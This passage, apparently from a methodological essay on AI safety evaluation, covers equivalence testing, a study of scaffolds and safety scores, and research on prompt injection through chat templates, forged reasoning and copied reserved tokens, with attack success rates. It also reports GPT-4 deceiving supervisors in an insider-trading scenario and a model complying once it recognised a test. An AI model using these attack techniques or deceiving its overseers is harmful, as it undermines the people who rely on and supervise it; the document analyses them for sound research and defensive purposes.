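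A very tight margin can also mean that the measure was stuck at one value, as when attack success rates stay at zero. One of Ferrara's two models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its answers could not have shown a difference between altered and unaltered runs. Its confidence in those answers did separate the two, with an AUROC of 0.647.

### How many trials a margin requires

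If the true gap is zero and the trials in the two formats are independent, the number needed in each format for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Here *p* is the success rate and *m* is the margin, both as proportions. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 1.282 gives each of the two tests a 90% chance of passing, which leaves a 20% chance that one of them fails.

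With a success rate of 20%, a 5-point margin needs about 1,100 trials per format and a 2-point margin needs about 6,850. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. The invented team ran 1,000 trials per format, so its 90% interval extends almost 3 points on either side of the measured gap, and it would have failed a 2-point test even if the two formats had given identical results.

Equivalence is easiest to show when the true gap is zero. If the true gap were one point, which is still inside a 2-point margin, the team would need about 19,800 independent trials per format.

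Pairing can reduce these numbers a lot. When the same items appear in both formats, the analyst replaces 2*p*(1−*p*) in the formula with the share of items whose result changes between formats.

| Share of items with a changed result | Items needed for a 2-point margin | Items needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (results unrelated, at a 20% success rate) | 6,850 | 1,100 |
| 15% | 3,210 | 510 |
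| 10% | 2,140 | 340 |
| 5% | 1,070 | 170 |

Suppose the 1,000 invented trials had been matched pairs, with 51 attacks succeeding only in JSON and 49 only in plain text. The totals would still be 200 and 202, but the 90% interval would shrink to −1.4 to +1.8 points, narrow enough to pass the 2-point test. But the team would have been lucky, because a test of that size passes only about 28% of the time even when the true gap is zero.

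The number of questions a benchmark needs also depends on the share of results that change. In Singh's data, a compressed model typically changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 14.0% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on only 4.8% of those in GPQA, a harder science test. A 2-point margin therefore requires about 2,160 questions for MMLU and 750 for GPQA. Treating the MMLU runs as independent would have raised the requirement to about 7,730.

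By the usual calculation, Singh's figures are too low to give the 80% chance he states. His formula uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.282, which gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing. The chance that both pass when the true difference is zero is then only about 60%. Raising it to 80% would take about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU.

These formulas treat each pair of results as independent. If an analyst runs the same 200 attacks on five models, the 1,000 pairs are not fully independent, because an attack that works better in JSON on one model may do so on the others too. The analyst can allow for this by resampling whole attacks, keeping all the models' results for each attack together.

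### Equivalence in a large safety study

Gringras used equivalence testing to examine whether scaffolds make models less safe. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. He tested six models without a scaffold and with each of three scaffolds.

- ReAct has the model work in a loop of thinking, acting and observing. This version had no outside tools, so it added only structured reasoning.
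- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer and can ask for up to two revisions.
- Map-reduce splits the task into smaller questions, has the model answer them separately, and combines the answers.

Every model answered the same 2,617 items in all four conditions, which gave 62,808 observations. The items came from tests of social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and refusing the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, the main analysis and the 2-point margin before collecting data, though he later reported several changes to the plan, including adding a sixth model and using a different statistical estimator.

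The table shows each model's safe-answer rate without a scaffold and the change, in points, with each scaffold.

| Model | No scaffold | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | −2.0 | −1.2 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.3 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | −0.7 | −3.2 | −8.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.5% | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
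| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.7 | +0.9 |
| All six | 72.8% | −0.7 | −0.6 | −7.3 |
| 95% interval | | −1.2 to −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.0 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The average loss with ReAct was both significant (p = 0.012 after correction for multiple tests) and equivalent to zero within 2 points. The multi-agent loss was almost the same size and also passed the equivalence test, but was not significant (p = 0.066). A reader who considered only significance would conclude that ReAct harms safety and the multi-agent setup does not, although the two results are nearly identical. Map-reduce caused a significant loss well outside the 2-point margin.

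ReAct's loss was statistically significant only because the analysis paired the observations. When Gringras recalculated the interval as if they were independent, it widened to between −1.7 and +0.2 points, which includes zero. ReAct still passed the 2-point test, because the 15,702 observations in each condition kept the interval narrow.

The averages hide large differences between models. With the critic, GPT-5.2 and Mistral lost more than 3 points and Llama gained 3.7, so none of those three is equivalent within 2 points. Gringras admits in his blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, that the average equivalence for this scaffold is misleading. The effects on individual benchmarks are even larger. With the critic, GPT-5.2 lost 11.9 points on BBQ and DeepSeek lost 9.7, while average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 83.1% to 87.4%.

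The map-reduce average of −7.3 points is also a poor description of the panel, because Opus and DeepSeek lost about 15 points while Gemini and Llama barely changed. A test for interaction across all the scaffolds gave a statistic of 511, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

Even the two results near zero combine a gain on the sycophancy items with a loss on the others. Under map-reduce, Llama resisted sycophancy on 29.8% of the items, up from 11.0%, and Gemini on 19.0%, up from 6.0%. Without the sycophancy items, Llama's score fell about 3 points and Gemini's about 2. Gemini's scores need particular care because 70.5% of its sycophancy answers were unreadable and Gringras counted them as unsafe.

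### Reruns that do not match the table

Gringras did a partial leave-one-model-out check, repeating the analysis once without GPT-5.2 and once without Opus. He removed GPT-5.2 because it did not accept the setting that turns off randomness, and Opus because he had used it to build most of the testing software. He reports a map-reduce loss of 6.4 points without GPT-5.2 and 8.0 without Opus.

Neither figure fits the results for individual models. Every model answered the same number of items, so the pooled change should be the plain average of the models' changes. That average is a loss of 7.0 points without GPT-5.2 and 5.6 without Opus. Removing Opus, the model with the largest loss, can't make the average loss bigger. The paper also reports a map-reduce loss of 2.2 points for Gemini in one place and a gain of 0.7 in another. Gringras replaced the sycophancy items during the project, so some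 of these numbers may come from an earlier version of the data.

The main conclusion holds despite the discrepancy. With any one of the six models removed, the average loss is still between 5.6 and 8.9 points, so no single model accounts for the loss. But the published reruns are not reliable evidence of how much any one model contributes.

### How map-reduce changed the questions

Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras traced 450 cases and found that only 0–4% of the calls for the parts still contained the options. He then built a version that passed the options along and tested it on TruthfulQA and BBQ questions. It recovered 89% of the loss for Opus, 73% for Mistral, 64% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama did slightly worse with the options than without them.

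This is good evidence that losing the options caused much of the damage in those four models. More than half of GPT-5.2's loss remained, so splitting the task probably harms it in some other way too.

### Multiple choice against open questions

The missing options led Gringras to ask how much the answer format affects safety scores. He gave five of the models (not Gemini) 220 matched items as both multiple-choice and open questions, each with and without map-reduce, for 4,400 observations. The table combines the results with and without map-reduce.

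| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models looked safer on all three safety benchmarks, including BBQ, when they answered in their own words instead of choosing from options, but they did worse on MMLU, where seeing the right answer among the options helps. The paper's recommendations mistakenly state that multiple choice inflates BBQ scores by 16 points, although its results show that multiple choice lowers them.

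The BBQ gap looks like a real format effect, since all five models scored between 13.3 and 20.8 points higher when answering in their own words than in multiple choice. About three-quarters of the gap came from questions that do not give enough information to answer. Models nearly always said so when answering freely, but in multiple choice they sometimes picked a stereotyped option, even though "unknown" was available and counted as correct. Seeing the options seems to make models more likely to guess.

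For sycophancy, the gap depends much more on the model. Opus gained 32.9 points and Mistral 31.4, while GPT-5.2 gained 2.9. The average of 19.6 overstates how much GPT-5.2's score depends on the format.

Scoring is the main alternative explanation, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. The result for facts about AI is evidence against a judge that is lenient about everything, but the judge could still be lenient about bias or sycophancy. To check this, Gringras had GPT-5.2 rescore 200 open answers. Its scores differed from the original judge's on 18 and were stricter overall by 4 points. Stricter scoring would lower the scores on open questions and so narrow the gaps on the safety benchmarks, although Gringras says it would preserve or even widen the format gap. Still, 11 of the 18 disagreements were about refusals, which were not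 part of the format test. The BBQ judgments matched on 98% of answers, so the judge can't explain a 16-point gap there.

These format gaps alone do not explain the map-reduce loss, because they run in the opposite direction. Models gave more safe answers when BBQ questions came without answer options, yet DeepSeek's biased answers rose from 2.5% to 29.5% under map-reduce. Gringras suggests that the model works on the parts without seeing the options and then has to pick a letter at the end. This is plausible, and it would mean that the problem is a mismatch between two stages of the scaffold, not that open questions are worse for safety.

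### Whether the smaller test supports a 2-point claim

Gringras also concludes from the 4,400 observations that map-reduce has practically no effect when the answer format stays the same, but the test is too small to support that conclusion. He describes the remaining effects as typically below 2 points and consistent with equivalence within that margin, on every benchmark and in both formats.

Each format has 220 items and five models, which gives 1,100 pairs of answers with and without map-reduce. In the main study, adding a scaffold changed the result for 14.7% of pairs. At that rate, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin needs about 3,150 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. With 1,100 pairs, the 90% interval would extend 1.9 points on either side of the measured effect, so the test could pass only if the measured effect were within about 0.1 points of zero. The chance of that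 is about 7%, even if the true effect is exactly zero. The 1,100 pairs would be enough only if about 5% of them or fewer changed.

A measured effect below 2 points does not establish equivalence either, because the whole interval must fall inside the margin. This is harder to achieve on a single benchmark. BBQ had 60 items, or 300 pairs per format, and could show equivalence only if fewer than about 4.4% of those pairs changed. That is realistic for the open questions, where the models gave five unsafe answers out of 600, but less so for the multiple-choice version.

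Gringras calculated that 60 items are enough to detect a 16-point effect in one model, so the test was well suited to finding the large format gaps. The weakness of the equivalence claim does not undermine those findings.

More fundamentally, the smaller test seems to contradict the main study. Map-reduce lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by 19.5 points in the main study but had no detectable effect on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions in the smaller test. Gringras treats this as evidence that the loss disappears when the format is held constant, but the main study also gave multiple-choice questions and required a letter in both conditions. If map-reduce dropped the answer options in both studies, the smaller test failed to reproduce the accuracy loss and does not explain it. If map-reduce kept the options in the smaller test, the result would support his account, as does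 the separate experiment that passed them along.

In another experiment, increasingly insistent scaffold instructions to check answers for bias lowered Mistral's BBQ accuracy by 22 points and Opus's by 2.3. Gringras describes the Opus loss as within the 2-point margin, although 2.3 points is outside it. With 300 items per condition, the interval would also extend well beyond 2.3 points unless very few answers changed.

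A larger version of the format test could settle the question. With the same five models, it would need about 630 items in each format, nearly three times as many as before, and more if the models tend to change their answers on the same items.

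## Evidence that a weakness belongs to the format

When Gringras compared multiple-choice and open questions about social bias, all five models did worse on multiple choice. The gap between tool outputs and tool descriptions, however, ran in opposite directions in different models. If several models share a weakness, that is a good first reason to attribute it to the format. Three other kinds of evidence can strengthen the case, but all four have limits.

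- The weakness recurs in models that different teams built. That makes a fault in one model an unlikely cause, but the models may have similar training data, and the tester usually applies the same attacks and the same scoring to all of them.
- The weakness shrinks when a tester alters the format and leaves the model alone. This is the most direct evidence, provided nothing else changed with the format, but it covers only the models tested.
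- The weakness grows with the amount of the suspect feature. A trend over several levels is harder to put down to chance than a single gap. Any other feature that rises and falls with the suspect one would produce the same trend, though.
- A known mechanism explains the weakness. This counts for most when the mechanism predicted results that nobody had yet seen, and for little when someone fitted it to the results afterwards.

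Researchers have collected all four kinds of evidence about chat templates.

### Markers for who is speaking

A language model receives a conversation as one stream of tokens, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier reasoning and web pages fetched by its tools. A chat template divides the stream with markers that assign each stretch to a role, such as user or tool. Software adds the markers, and the model learns in training what they mean. The roles carry different authority, so a model should act on a user's request but treat a tool's output as information.

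Templates differ between models, so a claim about "chat templates" covers a family of formats. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different markers for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2's template has no system role, so the researchers ran it without the safety instructions they gave the other two models.

### ChatBug

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made an early case in *ChatBug* that chat templates themselves are flawed. They argue that training teaches models to follow a rigid format that users are free to break. An attacker can therefore leave out the template's markers, or write past the end of the user's turn and begin the model's reply.

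They tested eight models on 520 harmful requests and scored the answers in two ways. One method counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The other used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the answer was harmful. The table gives attack success rates from the second method. Where they tried two borrowed templates, it shows the higher rate.

| Model | Ordinary request | No markers | Another template | Reply begun by attacker |
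|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not possible | not possible | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not possible | not possible | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not possible | not possible | 24.2% |

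Writing the start of the model's reply raised the attack success rate on all eight models, from six developers. Removing the markers raised it on all five models whose interfaces allowed the change. The size of the effect varies a lot, partly with the exact attack. When the opening words were tailored to each request, success on Claude 2.1 rose from 8.5% to 83.1%, while on Claude 3 it fell from 24.2% to 11.0%.

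The scoring method also affects how vulnerable a model appears relative to others. With the markers removed, Vicuna's rate was 90.6% when scored by refusal phrases, the highest of the five models, but 40.4% when scored by the judge, the fourth highest.

The results support the proposed mechanism less well than they support the recurrence. If models depended on their exact format, a borrowed template should be about as dangerous as no template. That was true of Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but borrowed templates raised the rate by 3.3 points or less on the two Llama models and lowered it on Mistral. Jiang and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that safety training carries over between templates. Refusals in those three models seem to depend on having some recognisable conversation format, rather than their exact one.

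They also retrained Vicuna on examples of these attacks and kept its template. After 20 passes through the data, the rate with no markers fell from 40.4% to zero, and the rate with a begun reply fell from 89.4% to 1.9%. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 6.28 to 6.02. These results show that the template alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. The weakness comes from training a model on a template without teaching it what to do when someone abuses the template. The test attacks were of the same kinds as the training attacks, so the results don't show protection against new ones.

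Changing the template instead is difficult. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes moving Gemma-2-2B to another template with 10,000 training examples, after which its score on a general benchmark fell from 41.2 to 28.8. Because this kind of experiment changes both the model and the format, a change in attack success would be hard to attribute to either.

Newer models still have the second weakness, but to very different degrees. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), supplying the start of a model's reasoning multiplied the attack success rate by 3.34 on average, but raised it from 0.6% to 96.3% on Seed-OSS-36B.

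### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, arguing that models infer who is speaking partly from the style of the text, which can outweigh the role markers.

The main test exploits the private reasoning that many models write before answering. A model normally acts on its own conclusions without rechecking them. The attacker puts a passage in the user's message that imitates this reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. If the model relied on the markers to tell who wrote the text, it would treat the passage as someone else's argument.

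Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on 313 harmful requests. They mainly tested six OpenAI models, which complied with 0–4% of the requests without the forged reasoning, and used three models from other developers as a check.

| Model | Attack success with forged reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini | above 80% each |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 17% to 52% |
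| GLM-4.6 | 92% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 84% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 74% |

Plainly irrelevant reasons worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the quality of the argument can't explain the success.

To test whether style mattered, Ye and colleagues had a model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, with a large fall for every model in the main panel. The size of the fall varied, since the GPT-5 model that started at 17% could drop by at most 17 points. All the models in the panel come from OpenAI, and Ye and colleagues explain in a later write-up that OpenAI's models had an unusually distinctive reasoning style at the time. The results on the three models from outside OpenAI are good evidence that the attack works across developers, but weaker evidence that style is the reason, because the restyling results cover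 only the OpenAI models.

Ye and colleagues also measured the suspect feature inside the models. They wrapped identical neutral text in the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which markers surrounded the text. They then applied the probe to ordinary conversations in four models from three developers. It still assigned user-written text a 76–88% probability of being user text after the researchers had marked it as tool output.

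Removing one element of style at a time gives a rough dose-response test. The middle column is the probe's estimated probability that the forged passage is the model's own reasoning.

| What the rewrite removed | Reads as own reasoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases | 60% | 42% |
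| Clipped sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All of these | 20% | 10% |

The two columns fall together, as the mechanism predicts. The exact levels are doubtful because the paper attributes this table to gpt-oss-20b alone, but that model's result in the main test was above 80%, not 61%.

Across all 626 original and restyled forgeries, attack success rose from 9% in the group the probe scored as least like the model's own reasoning to 90% in the group it scored as most like it. Most of this trend could come from the contrast between original and restyled forgeries, which differ in many ways besides their probe scores.

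A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the malicious command fixed and changing only the words around it, such as a false statement about who wrote it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command read more like user text. The surrounding words might still affect the model in ways other than changing which speaker it attributes the command to, but they can't have made the command itself more persuasive.

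### An independent check

Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for security flaws, repeated part of the work on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and described the results on the forum LessWrong. The original forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the restyled ones 25%. The effect of style appeared again, but in a small sample and on a model the first study had also used.

Mogford then tested whether the internal reading causes compliance or only accompanies it. Pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction left attack success about the same, but so did pushing it along a direction built specifically to change compliance, so the method was too weak to show either way. Replacing the forged passage's internal activity with that of the restyled version cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size had the same effect.

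One of his findings does count against the probe, because its reading no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. One of the original paper's authors replied that restyling changes many things at once, and that the experiment with the fixed command gives cleaner evidence of cause. That seems right. Style clearly changes attack success in these models, whatever the internal mechanism, so the uncertainty mainly affects the choice of repair. Retraining a model to recognise roles will work only if its sense of role drives compliance.

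### Changing the markers without changing the text

Restyling an attack changes its words, but *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the format while keeping every character the same.

Attackers often copy template markers into a tool's output to make their text look like a new turn of the conversation. The tokenizer can encode such a marker as one reserved token, the same one that marks real turns, or as several ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to identical text. Because the second version is longer, the researchers compared it with a control that kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of tokens elsewhere. They ran 400 cases of each of two attack types on four models.

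| Model | Attack type | Reserved tokens | Ordinary pieces | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 |
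| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 |

This comparison is the best evidence on templates because it keeps the model, the request and the text fixed. The mean gap over the four models is 42.6 points, and removing any one model leaves it between 35.8 and 55.3. Qwen3-8B is the outlier, and including it lowers the mean.

Zhan and colleagues also propose a mechanism. In the later stages of training, reserved tokens appear only where a real turn begins, so the token itself can become a signal that instructions follow. Two results fit this explanation. In three pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions favoured the reserved marker more than the version without that training did. On Llama-3.1, swapping in the internal representation of a different reserved token kept the attack's success rate at 96.1%.

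The results also limit the claim that style matters more than markers. In three of these four models, genuine-looking markers accounted for most of the forged text's effect. Ye and colleagues mostly studied attacks that did not copy the target's own markers, so both accounts can be true. A model can use both markers and style as cues, and models differ in how much weight they give each.

*ChatInject* (2025) reports that attacks on open-weight models generally succeeded less often with another model's template than with the target's own, and that templates more like the target's tended to transfer better. For three commercial models whose templates are secret, *ChatInject* infers similarity from successful attacks, so those results can't also count as evidence that similarity causes success.

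The size of the effect depends on the task. In AgentDojo's longer agent tasks, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. Always encoding copied markers as ordinary pieces is an incomplete defence. Attackers regained most of their success by searching for alternative spellings, reaching 92.2% on Llama-3.1 compared with 98.0% when there was no defence.

### The test of 42 models

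Dave Fisher followed up the role-confusion paper with more than 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models and reported the results on LessWrong. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, resisted all 90 attempts against it and still answered the users' questions. Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, failed to resist 80 of its 90.

Chance can't explain that contrast, which may suggest that the weakness belongs to particular models. But the weakness was also widespread, since Gemma 3 4B was the only one of the 42 models to resist everything. A total out of 90 also doesn't measure how much a model's results differ between formats. Mistral Large 3 obeyed even the plain version of the injection, which had no forged markers, and this suggests that it tends to obey tool output in general.

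The comparison relevant to format comes from Claude Opus 5, which ignored a plain instruction in a tool's output in all six tries. It complied in two of six tries when the instruction had forged markers in a generic style, and in five of six when the markers were in the style of Llama 3. When Fisher removed the markers and kept a calm wording, compliance returned to zero. Compared with zero out of six, an exact test gives p = 0.015 for the Llama 3 style and p = 0.45 for the generic style. Six tries per condition can reveal only very large effects in a single model.

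Fisher also reports finding four errors in the scoring and design. One was that a model counted as compromised if it mentioned the attacker's code word while refusing. He had saved every response, so he could rescore them. Some models also recognised the test. Qwen3.5 identified the injection in 62 of 86 trials and complied in 39 of those, apparently because it guessed that the tester wanted compliance.

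The kind of instruction injected had a larger effect than its tone. Models followed an instruction to add something to their answer in 88.5% of trials, but followed a similarly calm instruction to abandon the user's question in only 34.4%. A test that uses only one kind of instruction could therefore make the same model look safe or unsafe, depending on which kind it uses.

This is one person's forum report, so it only weakly supports any ranking of the 42 models. It better supports the more modest claims that vulnerability varies widely between models and that size alone doesn't predict it. The two gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each failed 80 of 90 attempts. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family, the failure rate fell from 94% for the smallest model to 34% for the largest.

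### Why a shared flaw can show in only some models

For an attack through a forged role to work, the model must first mistake the text for a trusted speaker's and then follow its instructions. Suppose three models share a template flaw that makes the first step succeed 80% of the time, but they differ in how often they then comply.

| Model | Complies once mistaken | Attack success | Success after a repair that cuts mistakes to 10% |
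|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 72% | 9% |
| Y | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Z | 5% | 4% | 0.5% |

All three models have the same flaw, but a tester who saw gaps of 63, 35 and 3.5 points might attribute it to model X alone. The ratios are better evidence because the repair cuts attack success to an eighth of its former level in every model. Model Z's other training protects it from this attack, but a request it is more likely to follow could expose the flaw.

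Training can hide a flaw in the same way. Ye and colleagues write that leading commercial models now mostly withstand forged reasoning, but seem to do so by rejecting reasoning that sounds wrong, without having learned to recognise roles properly. If so, a more convincing forgery might still work.

A model can also have a second route to the same failure. When Zhan and colleagues removed the reserved tokens, Qwen3-8B's behaviour barely changed, because the model identified the forged turn by reasoning about its text. When they suppressed the reasoning, the gap for direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points, showing that the model was already sensitive to reserved tokens.

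The choice of measure can also hide a flaw. Deng and colleagues earlier split the markers on Qwen3-8B into single characters and reported no effect, because the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues used the same split but counted successful attacks, and found a gap of 54 points. With ordinary word pieces they found a gap in the same direction but of only 8 points, so their conclusion that the gap doesn't depend on how the marker is split holds for its direction but not its size. Single characters may make the marker's text harder to read, which would matter most for a model that relies on that text.

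Finally, the same attack can test some models harder than others, because forged reasoning in one model's style, or markers from one model's template, will resemble some targets more than others. Serving software adds to the differences. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, Zhan and colleagues found 255 whose settings let some tool markers through the standard defence.

Explanations like these can be used to defend any claim about a format, because anyone can say that the resistant models have the flaw but that it is masked. Each explanation therefore needs a test it could fail, such as suppressing Qwen3-8B's reasoning and checking whether the gap appears. Fisher's results include no such test for Gemma 3 4B, whose perfect score could come from good training, from forged markers that looked nothing like its own, or from not having the flaw.

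## Generalising from a few models to a claim about a format

Suppose a team tests only model F from the invented panel. Attacks on it succeed 12% of the time in plain text and 72% in JSON, so the team announces that JSON is unsafe. The team's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Model F fails in JSON.
2. The JSON format causes the failure.
3. Other models resemble model F.
4. Therefore, JSON is unsafe.

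The evidence that F fails is good. With 200 attempts, the 95% interval for its failure rate in JSON runs from about 66% to 78%. The evidence would be weaker if the team had kept reusing a few attack texts, because the result might then apply only to those texts.

A matched comparison could show that JSON causes the failure in F, but it wouldn't show that JSON causes it in other models. The team has no evidence that other models resemble F, and none of the other five in the invented panel does. Even testing several models doesn't guarantee that the result will hold for others. In the prompt-injection study, predictions based on other providers' models did worse than a fixed rule of always attacking through tool outputs.

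Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what "unsafe" means. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) distinguishes existential claims ("there is a model that...") from claims about all models. One case proves an existential claim. If "JSON is unsafe" means that some model is much easier to attack in JSON, F proves it without the premise about resemblance. That is often all a security team needs, since F's users are at risk however other models behave.

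One case shows very little about models in general. If the team had picked F at random from a large population of models, F's failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of that population fails, because if fewer than 5% failed, a randomly picked model would fail less than 5% of the time. If the team picked F because it had heard that F was weak, the result doesn't support even this lower bound.

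### Calling a format safe because one model coped

The reverse mistake is to conclude that JSON is safe because model A's attack success rate rose only from 10% to 12%. If none of *n* randomly chosen models fails, the share of all models that fail could still be as high as *q* at 95% confidence, where $(1-q)^n=0.05$.

| Models tested, all of which coped | Share of models that could still fail |
|---|---|
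| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A team that tested only models A to E would see the same result in all five, but almost half of all models could still behave like F.

These figures also assume that the test exposes every model that has the weakness. Milička points out that saying language models cannot do something only means that researchers have not found a way to make a model do it. Similarly, a model that resists one set of attacks in JSON may fail against a better set.

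### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had a similar problem in the 1960s. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark made the basis of a well-known critique in 1973. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter tests many people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that nouns are significantly easier, while another picks different words and finds that verbs are significantly easier.

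Both results could hold up with new participants if each experimenter kept the same words, because one list happened to have easy nouns and the other easy verbs. Neither result is strong evidence about nouns and verbs in general. The experimenters treated their words as fixed, as if other words would have given the same result, when the words were only a sample. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

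The remedy is to treat the words as a random factor, meaning one whose levels come from a larger population. According to *To transform or not to transform*, this lets researchers infer whether an effect generalises beyond the units they sampled. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that in extreme cases the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that the corrected tests were very conservative when words or people varied little, so they can miss real effects.

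Ball and colleagues looked for the same problem in tests of GPT-4. They collected about 37,000 responses to tasks with one correct answer, usually 500 for each condition. In the counting task, the prompt contained a list that repeated two words, such as "mango" and "peach", in random order and asked how often the first word appeared. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| List length | Question before list | Question after list | "Airedale" and "aspidistra" instead | 70% of the list is "mango" |
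|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

The usual margin of error for the 61.2% score is about 4 points either way, but moving the question to the end raised the score by 27 points. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the uncertainty about whether GPT-4 can count, because it accounts for random variation in the lists but not for the choice of wording or of words to count.

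The paper's other tasks show that a format can help on one task and hurt on another. With a name attached to each of 11 numbers, GPT-4 found the median more often (89.6%, up from 68.4%) but sorted the list correctly much less often (52.0%, down from 94.9%). A tester who used only one of these tasks would have reached a confident but wrong conclusion about the format.

The effect of wording also differed between models. With 15 words in the list, putting the question last raised GPT-4's score by 27 points but lowered GPT-3.5's from 61.8% to 55.6%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

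Two wordings are too few to estimate how much wording matters in general, and the prompts did not encourage step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped. The percentages are also a poor guide to current models. But the experiment shows that a small, apparently harmless choice can change the results by far more than the sampling error that most testers report.

### A safety test that some models failed mainly as published

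A safety test with a single prompt is an extreme case of the fallacy. In 2024, Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario that tempts a model to trade on inside information. Under pressure, GPT-4 would make the trade and deceive its supervisors. Other testers later wrote 200 versions of the scenario with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, ranging from much shorter than the original to much longer. They ran every version 100 times on each of several models and recorded how often the model helped with the illegal trade.

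Llama 3.3 helped more than 85% of the time with the published prompt but about 1% of the time with shorter versions. Qwen 3 never helped when the prompt was much shorter, but helped about 30% of the time when it was slightly shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Llama 2 helped more often as prompts approached the published length and kept helping at a high rate with longer ones, but it helped no more often with the published text than with others of similar length.

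A hundred runs of the published prompt would precisely measure Llama 3.3's response to that prompt, but not how the model handles insider trading in general. Those runs would make the model look very likely to break the law, whereas a hundred runs of a short version would make it look safe.

The testers suspect that the published prompt had entered the models' training data, but their evidence does not establish this. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 also failed more often on new wordings of about the same length, so length or detail could explain much of the pattern. A much shorter version may also put less pressure on the model. If developers had trained on a known safety test, one might expect more refusals, not fewer. Testing a new, unpublished scenario of the same length would help separate these explanations.

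### Counting models instead of trials

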